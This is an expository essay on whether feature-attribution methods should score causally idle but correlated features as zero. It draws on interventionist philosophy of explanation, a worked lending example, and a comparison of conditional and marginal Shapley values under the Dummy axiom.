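# Whether feature attributions for learned models should exclude correlated but causally idle features

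## Feature attributions, correlation and causal use

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each input, or feature, contributed to one output of a trained model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists the purposes of such scores as checking a model and its data, finding new associations in science, and choosing something to change in the world.

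The model is a function f that takes feature values x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number f(x), and the attribution is a list of d scores. For a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, and a reasonable score for feature i is βᵢxᵢ. This score compares the feature's actual value with zero, which is itself a choice, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Most models in current use have no such coefficients to read off, so researchers have proposed dozens of methods for producing scores. These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

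Some of the disagreement comes from correlated features. A feature can be closely correlated with something the model uses and still have no effect on what the model computes. Attribution methods differ in whether they give such a feature a score of zero.

### A lending model

Suppose a lender has trained a model on two entries from an application form: annual income, in thousands, and postcode, which is either north or south. The model returns an estimated probability that the applicant will repay, and training has left it with a very simple rule:

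f(income, postcode) = income / 100

Changing only the postcode on an application never changes the score, so an applicant who earns 80 gets 0.80 with either postcode. But people in the north earn more, 72 on average against 48 in the south, so the average score is 0.72 in the north and 0.48 in the south. Postcode is therefore a decent predictor of the score in past applications.

Postcode is *causally idle* in this model because changing its value while holding all other inputs fixed does not change the output. It is also an *idle correlate*, a causally idle feature that is statistically associated with features the model uses.

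The 0.80 is the model's *output*. Whether the applicant repays is the *target*, the real-world quantity that the lender trained the model to predict. It is easy to confuse the two. Haufe and colleagues discuss a bank whose attribution method recommends a higher salary to an applicant it has turned down. A higher salary may well change the model's decision from rejection to approval. People typically also assume that it would lower the risk of default, but that is a separate claim about the borrower rather than the model.

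So "postcode is important" could mean at least three things. It could mean that changing the postcode changes the output, which is false. It could mean that postcode is associated with the target, which is probably true, since postcode is correlated with income and income is presumably correlated with repayment. Or it could mean that postcode causes the target, so that moving somebody north would make them more likely to repay, which can't be determined from the information on the form.

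A feature's attribution score can be higher or lower than its causal effect would suggest. In *FADO*, a method for estimating real-world effects from tables of data, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) use five small causal systems to compare each feature's score under SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, with its true effect on the target. In one system, a feature X₁ affects the target only through X₂. SHAP gives X₁ little importance because the predictor already has X₂, yet manipulating X₁ would have a large effect. In another, the feature is a consequence of the target, so it predicts the target well, but changing it would have no effect. Lending has parallels to both. Education might raise income and so make repayment more likely, while a model that uses income ignores education completely. A debt collector's letter would be an excellent sign of default, but destroying it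 would not get the loan repaid. Calling a feature "idle" therefore describes only its role in the model, and the feature may still be a cause in the world.

### Use and association

A longer form might also record the applicant's bank balance, the number of days since payday and a random reference number. A better model might use the balance, but balances jump on payday for everyone, reliable or not. The model can use the days since payday to subtract that jump and get a more accurate measure of the applicant's finances. The table sorts four of the features by whether this model uses them and whether they correlate with repayment.

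| | Associated with repayment | Not associated with repayment |
|---|---|---|
| **The model uses it** | Income | Days since payday (a suppressor) |
| **The model does not use it** | Postcode (an idle correlate) | Reference number |

Any sensible method should score income and ignore the reference number. The dispute is about features that are either correlated with the target or used by the model, but not both. Days since payday, for example, is a *suppressor*, a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but that a model uses to remove noise from another feature.

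Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a numerical medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. His glucose reading is G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U, where C is the carbohydrate he ate, Y is 1 if he has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and how much carbohydrate a patient eats is independent of whether he has it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with a reading of 129 who ate 60 units of carbohydrate has a 15 per cent chance of diabetes, the same as before the test. If he ate 35 units, the chance is about 91 per cent. If he ate 110, it is less than one in ten thousand, because the breakfast already accounts for the glucose. A good model must therefore use C, although C on its own carries no information about diabetes.

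Suppressors also occur in real data. *Common and distinct predictors of non-symbolic and symbolic ordinal number processing*, which followed children through the early school years, found that skill at comparing quantities correlated at only 0.03 with later change in the ability to order written numbers. It still improved the prediction of that change when combined with other measures. Martin and Haufe note that older works define "suppressor" in contradictory ways, and their own usage allows a suppressor to be informative about the target as well. The narrower sense, which excludes such features, is more useful here because it gives suppressors their own cell in the table.

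Two natural standards for a good attribution give different results for these cells. If a score should reflect use, then days since payday deserves a score and postcode does not. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical dependency with the target. On that standard, days since payday must score zero because it is a suppressor. Postcode may score above zero but doesn't have to, because the standard makes dependency necessary for importance, not sufficient. Someone could therefore consistently reject scores for both suppressors and idle correlates, but couldn't defend both positions by appeal to use alone.

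### Observing a value and setting it

An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), education and health insurance normally influence who takes a drug for hypertension, but in a randomised trial a coin flip decides. The notation for setting X to x is do(X = x).

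A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly cause which. An intervention on X deletes the arrows that point into X and leaves everything else in place. Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that the strong assumptions in such a graph are the missing arrows. A missing arrow means there is no direct influence, while an arrow means only that there may be one, of some size.

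The standard illustration is a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from Jeffrey (1969). Falling air pressure lowers the mercury and then causes a storm. The drop in the mercury predicts the storm, but pushing the mercury down by hand would not cause one.

The lending example works in the same way if family wealth is a common cause of postcode and income, with no arrow between those two. Say that half of all applicants come from wealthy families. They earn 80, and 80 per cent of them live in the north. The other half earn 40, and 20 per cent of them live in the north. Since the two halves are of equal size, 80 per cent of the people one finds in the north come from wealthy families, and

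E[income | postcode = north] = 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72.

To see what happens when somebody sets the postcode, write the joint probability as one factor for each variable given its direct causes: P(wealth) × P(postcode | wealth) × P(income | wealth). Pearl's rule for an intervention is to strike out the factor for the variable that one sets. Without P(postcode | wealth), wealth keeps its original fifty-fifty split, so

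E[income | do(postcode = north)] = 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60.

Setting the postcode to south also gives 60, so setting the postcode does not change the expected score. Observing it shifts the expected score by 0.24 between north and south.

The calculation depends on the graph, which the spreadsheet does not contain. Suppose instead that the north has better-paid jobs, so that an arrow runs from postcode to income and wealth plays no part. The same averages of 72 and 48 could appear in the data, but now moving people north would raise their income to 72 on average. This illustrates Pearl's general point that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

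But postcode is idle in the model under either graph. If moving north leads to a better-paid job, the applicant's score rises because the income entry has changed. Changing the postcode entry while holding the income entry fixed doesn't affect the score. "Intervening on postcode" can mean moving the person or editing the form, and only editing the form tests whether postcode is idle in the model.

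The difference between changing a feature in the world and changing a model's input also matters for suppressors. Haufe and colleagues describe a case in which Y and X₂ determine X₁, with X₁ = Y − X₂, and the model recovers the target Y by adding its inputs, x₁ + x₂. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −2 and the output is 1. If something in the world raises X₂ to 5, X₁ falls to −4 and the output stays at 1, which is why they say that interventions on X₂ would not affect the output. But if only the model's input x₂ is changed to 5, with x₁ left at −2, the output becomes 3. X₂ is therefore not causally idle in the sense used here, even though the output never varies with it in ordinary data.

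### The Shapley value

Many of the methods in this dispute rest on the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Chen and colleagues introduce it with a company that must divide its profit among employees. One asks how much each employee adds to every possible group of colleagues and takes a weighted average. For a model the employees are features, and a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which features can be revealed:

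$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here D is the set of all d features, S is a set of features already revealed, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i.

Take a model that returns 1 if an applicant has both a steady job and a guarantor, and 0 otherwise. Eighty per cent of applicants have a steady job, half have a guarantor, and the two are independent. For an applicant who has both:

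- v(nothing revealed) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- v(job) = 0.5
- v(guarantor) = 0.8
- v(job and guarantor) = 1

The two features can be added in either order, and each order has weight one half. The job adds 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 if it comes first and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The guarantor adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The two values sum to 0.6, which is the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 0.4. The guarantor gets more of the credit because fewer applicants have a guarantor than have a job.

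That calculation needed an assumed value for whatever had not yet been revealed. The choice was easy because the features were independent, so knowing about the job gave no information about the guarantor. Income and postcode are not independent, and when the postcode is revealed but the income is not, somebody has to decide which incomes to feed into f. The Shapley formula doesn't specify how. Marginal and conditional Shapley values, the two most common variants, differ only in the rule they use here. Sarpong and Commey write that this choice of v is often the most consequential modelling decision in Shapley-based attribution.

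### Should postcode score zero, and who could tell?

Chen and colleagues report a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. They describe a common intuition that a feature the model does not use should score zero, but they also note that spreading credit over correlated features may help detect a model that relies on a protected class through its proxies. Whether an idle correlate should score zero therefore depends partly on what the score is for.

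Whether a given feature is idle is a separate, factual question. For the lending model, we can read the answer from the formula. For a large network, we have to test, and a few tests in which the output does not change cannot prove that the feature is idle, since the output might depend on postcode only for applicants who earn more than 200.

The problem also arises inside networks, where a "feature" may be a direction in the activations that researchers extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a second trained model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) treats its attribution scores for such features as correlational because it computes them without any intervention. To check the scores, it sets a chosen feature to zero, or adds to it, and measures how the language model's behaviour changes.

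Such checks need many samples when the features are strongly correlated and the intervention is only partial. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) derives a lower bound on the number of samples needed to tell apart the effects of two features. The bound grows as 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the correlation that remains after the intervention, so raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred. A perfect intervention, which sets each feature exactly, removes the difficulty. The clerk with the form can intervene this way because she can type any postcode next to any income.

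## Philosophical arguments about causal relevance in explanation

Philosophers of science encountered causally idle features decades before machine learning researchers did, in counterexamples to the deductive-nomological theory of explanation. In this theory, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and a statement of the particular circumstances.

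Henry Kyburg's counterexample concerns a sample of table salt that has had a dissolving spell cast on it. All hexed salt dissolves in water, and this is hexed salt in water, so it dissolves. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the spell explains nothing, because salt dissolves without it. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) presents Wesley Salmon's version, in which every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones regularly takes them, so he avoids pregnancy. For White and d'Avila Garcez, the most important lesson is that a successful explanation of an event must state its causes.

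A lender could make the same kind of argument. Every northerner who earns 80 gets a score of 0.80, and this applicant is a northerner who earns 80, so she gets 0.80. All of this is true of the lending model, but being a northerner is as causally idle as the spell.

The spell and the pills are more like the random reference number on the application form than the postcode. Salt dissolves just as often without a spell, and men avoid pregnancy just as often without the pills, so a theory can exclude these features because they make no difference to the frequencies. The barometer is a harder case. Falling mercury does predict a storm, as a northern postcode predicts a higher score, so excluding it from the explanation requires some other reason.

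### Screening off

Salmon's answer, which he developed around 1970, was a test on probabilities. A factor D *screens off* a factor C from an outcome B if C adds nothing once D is known, while D does add something to C:

P(B | C and D) = P(B | D), but P(B | C and D) ≠ P(B | C).

Air pressure screens off the barometer from the storm, which means that once we know the pressure has dropped, the barometer reading gives us no further information about the storm. The reverse does not hold, because barometers sometimes stick, and then the pressure is the better guide.

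The test also works on the lending example. In the version where family wealth influences both features, 80 per cent of northerners earn 80 and the rest earn 40. Let B be a score of 0.80. Then:

- P(B | north) = 0.8
- P(B | income = 80) = 1
- P(B | north and income = 80) = 1

Income therefore screens off postcode, but not vice versa. The lender could learn this from past applications without looking at the formula.

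But the lender can only do this because some high earners live in the south. Suppose instead that everyone who earns 80 lives in the north and everyone who earns 40 lives in the south. Now all three probabilities equal 1, and neither feature screens off the other. A rival model, g, ignores income and returns 0.80 for north and 0.40 for south, so it gives the same output as the original model, f, on every application in the file. Postcode is idle in f and income is idle in g, but a test that uses only the probabilities in the file cannot distinguish the two models. They would differ on a new application from a southerner who earns 80, for whom f returns 0.80 and g returns 0.40.

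Correlations can leave the causal structure open even when features do not agree perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives an example with two systems of equations. With every coefficient set to 1 for simplicity, the first system is Y = X + U and Z = X + Y + V, where U and V are unmeasured influences. Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives Z = 2X + W, where W = U + V. The second system keeps Y = X + U but treats Z = 2X + W as the real mechanism for Z. Both systems imply the same correlations among X, Y and Z. But if somebody raised Y by one unit and left everything else alone, Z would rise by one in the first system and stay the same in the second.

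### Woodward's interventions

The philosopher James Woodward bases his theory of causal explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) on interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The theory needs an exact account of interventions, because deliberately changing X doesn't necessarily count as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experimenter who looks up the air pressure and then freely chooses to set a barometer dial to match. The dial still predicts the storm but doesn't cause it. The encyclopedia also describes a useless drug with a placebo effect. Patients who take it recover more often because of how the experimenter treated them, not because of the drug itself.

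Woodward's conditions rule out both cases. In the encyclopedia's version, an intervention I on X with respect to Y must satisfy four requirements:

- I alone determines the value of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. The drug trial fails here.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter with the pressure reading fails here.
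- I leaves the other causes of Y at their existing values, except for any that lie on the path from X to Y.

These conditions use causal terms, so they cannot reduce causation to something non-causal. They are useful because one can check them without already knowing whether X causes Y. The clerk's retyping of a postcode meets them. Her typing alone determines the entry, affects the score only through that entry, and does not change the income.

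Woodward also distinguishes two kinds of cause. X is a *total cause* of Y if some intervention on X changes Y, with everything downstream of X free to respond. X is a *direct cause* of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X changes Y while separate interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed. A direct cause may not be a total cause if its effects cancel, as in Haufe and colleagues' suppressor example, where a real-world change in X₂ also changes X₁ by the opposite amount. The table applies both notions to the cases introduced so far, assuming the form records the facts accurately.

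| Feature | Total cause of the output? | Direct cause of the output, given the other inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Yes | Yes |
| Postcode, if wealth influences both postcode and income | No | No |
| Postcode, if the north has better-paid jobs | Yes | No |
| X₂ in the suppressor example | No | Yes |

A feature is causally idle if it is not a direct cause of the output relative to the model's inputs. It may still be a total cause, so a method designed to measure total causes can correctly give it a non-zero score.

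### The verdict on idle correlates

Woodward requires an explanation to show what would have happened if things had been different. In the definition that White and d'Avila Garcez quote, explaining why Y has the value y requires a statement of X's actual value and a generalisation that relates changes in X to changes in Y. The generalisation must be at least approximately true. It must give the right value of Y when an intervention sets X to its actual value, and also for some other value of X that would have made Y different.

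"The score is income divided by 100" correctly gives a score of 0.50 if the northern applicant's income is changed from 80 to 50. "Northerners score 0.72 and southerners score 0.48" accurately reports the averages, but it fails as a generalisation about interventions because it implies that changing her postcode to a southern one would lower her score, which it would not.

The definition has a loophole because it allows X to be several variables at once. Somebody could offer "income divided by 100, whatever the postcode" as a generalisation about income and postcode together. It correctly predicts that the score falls to 0.50 if income changes from 80 to 50 and postcode from north to south. Postcode is then included in the explanation alongside income, much as the spell was included alongside the salt. Requiring each variable to pass by itself closes the loophole. White and d'Avila Garcez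 require this when they describe the generalisation as an equation whose independent variables are the direct causes of the effect.

The argument for a score of zero then runs as follows.

1. The thing to explain is the model's output, not the target.
2. Somebody can set each input while holding the others fixed.
3. An explanation of the output cites the inputs that are direct causes of it.
4. Changing a causally idle feature, with the other inputs held fixed, never changes the output. It is therefore not a direct cause.
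5. An attribution score measures how much a feature contributes to the output as a cause. An idle feature contributes nothing, so its score should be zero.

None of these steps uses correlation. If every wealthy family moved north, postcode would predict the score better, but f would return the same value for a southerner who earns 80. The steps therefore treat a correlated but idle feature the same way as the random reference number.

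The argument is valid, but it depends on several premises that a critic can dispute. Someone who wants scores to reveal proxies for a protected class can reject the claim that a score should measure causal contribution. Philosophers have also questioned whether models have causes at all, whether explanations must be causal, and whether it is always possible to change one feature alone. A more immediate problem is that "never changes the output" needs a careful definition.

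### When either of two features would be enough

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady job (x₁ = 1) or a guarantor (x₂ = 1), so the decision is f = x₁ OR x₂, where 1 means approval. An applicant has both. Removing either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there. If we test each feature by changing it alone for this applicant, both look idle, and apparently nothing explains the approval.

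Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. It is easy to handle for the model in general, because the definition of a direct cause lets us hold the other variables fixed at any value. With the guarantor set to 0, removing the job changes the output from 1 to 0, so the job is a direct cause. A feature is idle in the full sense only if changing it makes no difference under any setting of the other inputs.

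That leaves the question of what explains this particular approval, given that the applicant does have a guarantor. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed definitions of causation for particular events that use combinations of interventions. In simplified form, their 2005 definition counts x₁ = 1 as a cause of the approval because of the following test:

- Set x₂ to 0. With x₁ still at 1, the output remains 1, so this change has not destroyed the outcome by itself.
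- Now change x₁ to 0 as well. The output falls to 0.

By symmetry, the guarantor is a cause too. Under Halpern's modified definition of 2015, we can hold other variables only at their actual values, so neither feature alone is a cause. The two features together are the cause, and each is part of it, because changing both turns approval into rejection.

Both versions still exclude idle correlates. If the form also includes a postcode, changing it never alters the decision, whatever the job and guarantor. Changing job, guarantor and postcode together would turn approval into rejection, but Halpern and Pearl require a cause to be minimal, and the postcode drops out because changing the other two is enough. Without this requirement, anything changed along with a real cause, such as the spell on the salt, would count as part of the cause.

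The procedure has counterparts in ordinary experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a geneticist who suspects that a second group of genes takes over when the first stops working, so she holds the second group inactive and varies the first. Parts of a neural network can similarly compensate when researchers remove another part. The encyclopedia notes that accounts of this kind handle many, but not all, of the standard counterexamples.

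For attribution, checking every combination of feature values takes a lot of computation, since 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million. The Shapley value is one way to use combinations. It averages what a feature adds over every order in which the features can be revealed. If unrevealed features count as 0, the job adds 1 when it is revealed before the guarantor and 0 when it is revealed after, so the job and the guarantor each get one half. The postcode adds nothing in any order.

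### Applying the theory to machine learning

White and d'Avila Garcez adopt Woodward's theory outright as the standard for explaining a model's predictions, and they use it to criticise *counterfactual instances*, explanations that describe a slightly different applicant who would have got the result the real one wanted. In their example, Mr Jones earns $32,000, and the bank declines his loan application and tells him that $35,000 would have been enough. This answers one what-if question but doesn't show how income affects the model's predictions in general. His salary might make no difference until it reaches $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrols on an MBA.

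They want an equation as well as the instances, and their method, CLEAR, supplies both. It generates artificial inputs near the original, runs the model on them and fits a regression to the results. In one example from a census dataset, a neural network gives a person a 0.26 probability of earning over $50,000. Changing the person's entry to "married" raises the network's output to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicts 0.61, an error of 0.04. Publishing this error is useful because the equation only approximates the network, and a poor fit could assign a small nonzero coefficient to a feature that the network ignores.

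White and d'Avila Garcez also note that the regression coefficients in one common version of SHAP are Shapley values, and so do not directly measure how the prediction changes when a feature does. Interventionism therefore does not support every method that gives zero to idle features. Two methods could give zero to the same features and still assign quite different scores to the causally relevant ones.

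Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, reach a more sceptical conclusion about attention weights in language models. These numbers determine how much a network draws on each part of a text, and researchers often displayed them as a heatmap of the important words. They discuss two studies that cast doubt on this practice. Jain and Wallace found that they could scramble the weights in some cases without losing performance, and could find very different weights that left the output the same. Serrano and Smith set weights to zero, in some cases more than 90 per cent of them, with no effect on performance.

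Those weights may have been idle, or the output may have been overdetermined. The remaining 10 per cent might be sufficient for the output, and so might some of the weights that Serrano and Smith removed. Changing the weights also may not be a proper intervention. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that part of the apparent fragility comes from altering the attention weights while holding fixed the rest of a network that had learned together with them. When they required the whole model to be consistent, they could change the weights much less without changing the output.

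Grimsley and colleagues conclude that causal explanations from attention layers over text are impossible, because such explanations require surgical interventions, and that only non-causal explanations remain. "Impossible" seems too strong for networks in general. A researcher can overwrite a number inside a running network and leave every other number at that stage unchanged, which is a well-defined intervention on that number. But their caution is justified about whether this is also an intervention on the importance of a word.

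### Do models have causes?

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman questions whether causal vocabulary fits models at all. He now argues that a model is a mathematical object, and that mathematical objects don't cause anything. Earlier, he (in 2022) and Watson and Floridi (in 2021) had used the causal framework of Woodward, Halpern and Pearl to define explanations of models.

His first reason is that a trained model approximates a function from inputs to outputs, and researchers define and analyse it as such. His second is that the model is also software, which on the view he favours is an abstract specification. A computer running the model does contain causal processes, but it can have faults. If the lender's server crashed whenever the postcode was "south", the postcode would affect what appeared on the screen, but we would still call this a bug in the server rather than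 a fact about the model.

This objection barely weakens the case for giving idle features zero attribution. Buijsman restates Woodward's conditions on an intervention without the word "cause" and argues that changes to a model's input can meet them. We can replace one input, cut its dependence on whatever normally determines it, and know that the change reaches the output only through the function. The equality f(80, south) = f(80, north) is a fact of arithmetic, and it supports giving postcode zero whether we call the dependence causal or mathematical.

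Buijsman's account loses the direction of explanation. Causes explain effects and not the other way round, but an equation can be read in both directions. If the score is 0.80, the income must be 80, so why doesn't the score explain the income? Buijsman answers by appealing to the order of execution, since in any implementation the computer must have the input before it can calculate the output. Another proposed answer is that a given output usually corresponds to many possible inputs, but he finds this unconvincing because methods already exist that select a single closest input for a desired output.

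This difficulty matters less for idle correlates than for the features a model uses. Given a score of 0.80, one can solve the lending formula for the applicant's income but not for the postcode. A guess that the applicant lives in the north would have to rely on the population data, because the formula doesn't support inferences from score to postcode or from postcode to score.

### Other kinds of explanation

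Another objection is that causal explanation is only one of several kinds. Grimsley and colleagues sort philosophical theories of explanation into logical, causal and functional families, and note that philosophers have not settled on one. Some theories are rivals, while others suit different purposes. On the pragmatic theory, for example, an explanation answers a why-question, and the context determines what counts as relevant.

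This matters because people ask more than one question about a model. Suppose a regulator asks why northerners score higher than southerners on average. They score higher because they earn more and the model uses income. The answer has to mention postcode, even though it is causally idle, because the question is about a difference between postcodes. Buijsman discusses another example, a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues showing that three common statistical definitions of fairness between groups cannot all hold at once, except in special cases such as when the groups have equal base rates. If northerners repay more often than southerners, that difference helps explain why the lender's model fails at least one of the definitions, whether or not the model uses postcode.

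These are good explanations that involve idle correlates, but they explain a pattern across many applicants or a limit on what any model could achieve. They give no reason to think that the postcode contributed to one applicant's score of 0.80. Pluralism supports reporting the link between postcode and score as an association, but including it in a list of contributions to a single output would be misleading.

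Nancy Cartwright objects that interventionism takes one mark of causation, usefulness for control, and lets it override others, such as physical contact or the transfer of energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that interventionism does this, but replies that she offers no uncontroversial case in which the other marks identify causes better. Idle features seem to be a case in which they do worse. A computer may read the postcode, multiply it by a coefficient of zero and add the result to the total. A continuous physical process then connects the postcode to the score, even though the postcode makes no difference to the score.

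### Features that cannot change alone

Interventionism has more trouble with features defined in terms of other features. Suppose a form records debt, income and the ratio of debt to income, and the model returns 1 minus the ratio. An applicant with a debt of 40 and an income of 80 has a ratio of 0.5 and scores 0.5. Changing the debt entry to 20 while holding the other two fixed leaves the score unchanged, so debt is idle, and so is income by the same test. Suppose instead that the form records only debt and income, and the software calculates the ratio before passing it to the model. If we treat that calculation as part of the model, f(debt, income) = 1 − debt/income, and both features are direct causes. The two systems give the same score to every applicant who fills in the form accurately, and differ only in where we draw the boundary of the model.

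White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that Woodward's theory requires variables to be independently changeable, and that their method and similar ones assume they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of understanding this requirement. On the first, an intervention replaces a variable's value, and we don't ask how that could happen. The second, stricter one requires a coherent description of the change. A debt of 20, an income of 80 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.5 cannot all be true of one person, so the stricter notion rules out changing the debt alone if "debt" means what the person owes, but allows it if "debt" means the number entered in the debt box. Similarly, some statisticians regard race as impossible to manipulate, but we can change the entry for race on a form without knowing what it would mean to change a person's race.

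Treating the box as the variable makes the test possible, but the edited form is now an *off-distribution input*, a combination of values that the data never or almost never contain. The model's response to it may be an accident of training that never affects a real applicant. Changing debt, income and ratio together keeps them consistent, but only shows whether the group matters, not which member the model uses. The philosophical argument therefore gives a definite answer once somebody has specified the inputs, but it doesn't establish which inputs to use. That choice is even harder inside a neural network, where researchers also have to decide what the features are.

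### Leaving a feature out and scoring it zero

The irrelevance cases show that it is wrong to cite the spell as a reason why the salt dissolved, but not that it is wrong to mention the spell at all. "The salt would have dissolved without the spell" is true, and it would be informative to someone who believed in spells. Similarly, an interventionist can accept an explanation that omits the postcode or gives it a score of zero, but not one that presents a non-zero score as the postcode's causal contribution.

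Leaving a feature out of an explanation is nevertheless different from giving it an attribution of zero. A zero is a claim that can be wrong, whereas a feature may be left out only because there was no room for it or because nobody tested it. Mr Jones's counterfactual mentions his salary and not his education, but this does not show that the bank's model ignores education. White and d'Avila Garcez themselves suppose that an MBA would have reduced the salary he needed.

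An explicit zero for postcode is useful to an applicant who suspects that the lender marks down southerners, provided she knows what the zero covers. It might mean that changing the postcode made no difference on her application, or that it makes no difference on any application. In either case, it describes the effect of the postcode entry, not the treatment of southerners, who still score lower on average because they earn less. Researchers have begun to test whether users understand a list that includes zeros better than a shorter list without them.

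## Mathematical results on features the model does not use

The Shapley formula needs a value v(S) for every set S of revealed features, and the rule for filling in the unrevealed ones determines whether an idle correlate scores zero. Write x_S for the revealed values and X_S̄ for the unrevealed features, which are still random. Conditional and marginal Shapley values use these two rules:

$$\text{conditional: } v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S] \qquad\quad \text{marginal: } v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

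The conditional rule fills in the unrevealed features with values from people who match the applicant on the revealed ones, while the marginal rule uses values from anybody. If we know that an applicant lives in the north but not what she earns, the conditional rule averages over the incomes of northerners and gives 0.72. The marginal rule averages over all incomes and gives 0.60.

The marginal rule removes only the correlation between revealed and unrevealed features. If income and savings are both unrevealed, we take both values from the same person, which preserves their correlation. Some methods also remove the correlations among unrevealed features. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe one called Quantitative Input Influence, which draws each unrevealed feature separately.

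### Two features that always agree

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small example to show how much the rule matters. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so x₂ is idle. Each feature is 0 or 1, the two always agree, and each value occurs half of the time. For the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

| Revealed | Conditional rule | Marginal rule |
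|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when x₂ alone is revealed. Under the conditional rule, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the expected output is 1. Under the marginal rule, x₁ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Averaged over the two possible orders, the conditional Shapley values are:

- x₁: ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼
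- x₂: ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼

The marginal ones are:

- x₁: ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − ½) = ½
- x₂: ½ × (½ − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

Both pairs sum to ½, the difference between this output and the average output. The conditional values split that amount equally between the feature the model uses and the one it does not use.

The idle feature gets a smaller share when the correlation is weaker. For a northern applicant who earns 80, the lending model returns 0.80, which is 0.20 above its average of 0.60. Conditional values assign 0.14 of that 0.20 to income and 0.06 to postcode, while marginal values assign all of it to income and none to postcode.

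### The Dummy axiom

People often recommend Shapley values because they satisfy a list of axioms. One of these, as Kumar and colleagues state it, is that if adding player i to a group never changes v, then player i's Shapley value is zero. The score of ¼ for x₂ may seem to conflict with this axiom.

Conditional values satisfy Shapley's dummy axiom because it applies to v rather than f. Revealing x₂ raises the expected output from ½ to 1 under the conditional rule, so x₂ contributes to v even though f does not use it. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi's Dummy axiom applies to the model instead: if f does not depend on a feature, the feature must score zero. Janzing and colleagues, who call the same requirement Sensitivity, credit Sundararajan and Najmi with showing earlier that conditional values can violate it. A method can therefore satisfy all of Shapley's axioms and still assign nonzero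 scores to idle features.

Marginal values always satisfy the Dummy axiom. If f does not use feature i, the output is the same whether we enter the applicant's own value for i or somebody else's. So v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, and each term in the Shapley formula for i is zero. The same argument holds if we fill in every missing value from one fixed reference applicant. So although the Dummy axiom excludes the conditional rule, it doesn't single out the marginal rule.

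A score of zero also does not prove that a feature is idle. The lending model uses only income, yet income gets a marginal score of zero for an applicant who earns exactly the average of 60. Janzing and colleagues accept this kind of result, since a feature at its average value does not help explain why the output differs from the average.

### A program's inputs cause its output

For someone who rejects the Dummy axiom, Janzing and colleagues also have a causal argument for the marginal rule. Imagine that three inputs X₁, X₂ and X₃ are correlated because they share a common cause, and that all three affect an output Y. If we set X₁ to some value from outside, X₂ and X₃ keep the distribution they had before, so

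$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \sum_{x_2, x_3} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1, x_2, x_3]\, P(x_2, x_3).$$

This is the marginal rule. Replacing P(x₂, x₃) with P(x₂, x₃ | x₁) gives the conditional rule, which describes observing X₁ rather than setting it.

One objection is that real features rarely have such a simple causal structure. Income may depend on postcode, or postcode on income. Janzing and colleagues respond by separating each feature of the person from the corresponding input to the program, which is normally a copy of that feature. Intervening on the input stops the copying without changing the person, and no input causes another. The marginal rule therefore gives the effect of setting the inputs, regardless of how the features affect one another. It assumes only that the program's inputs cause its output.

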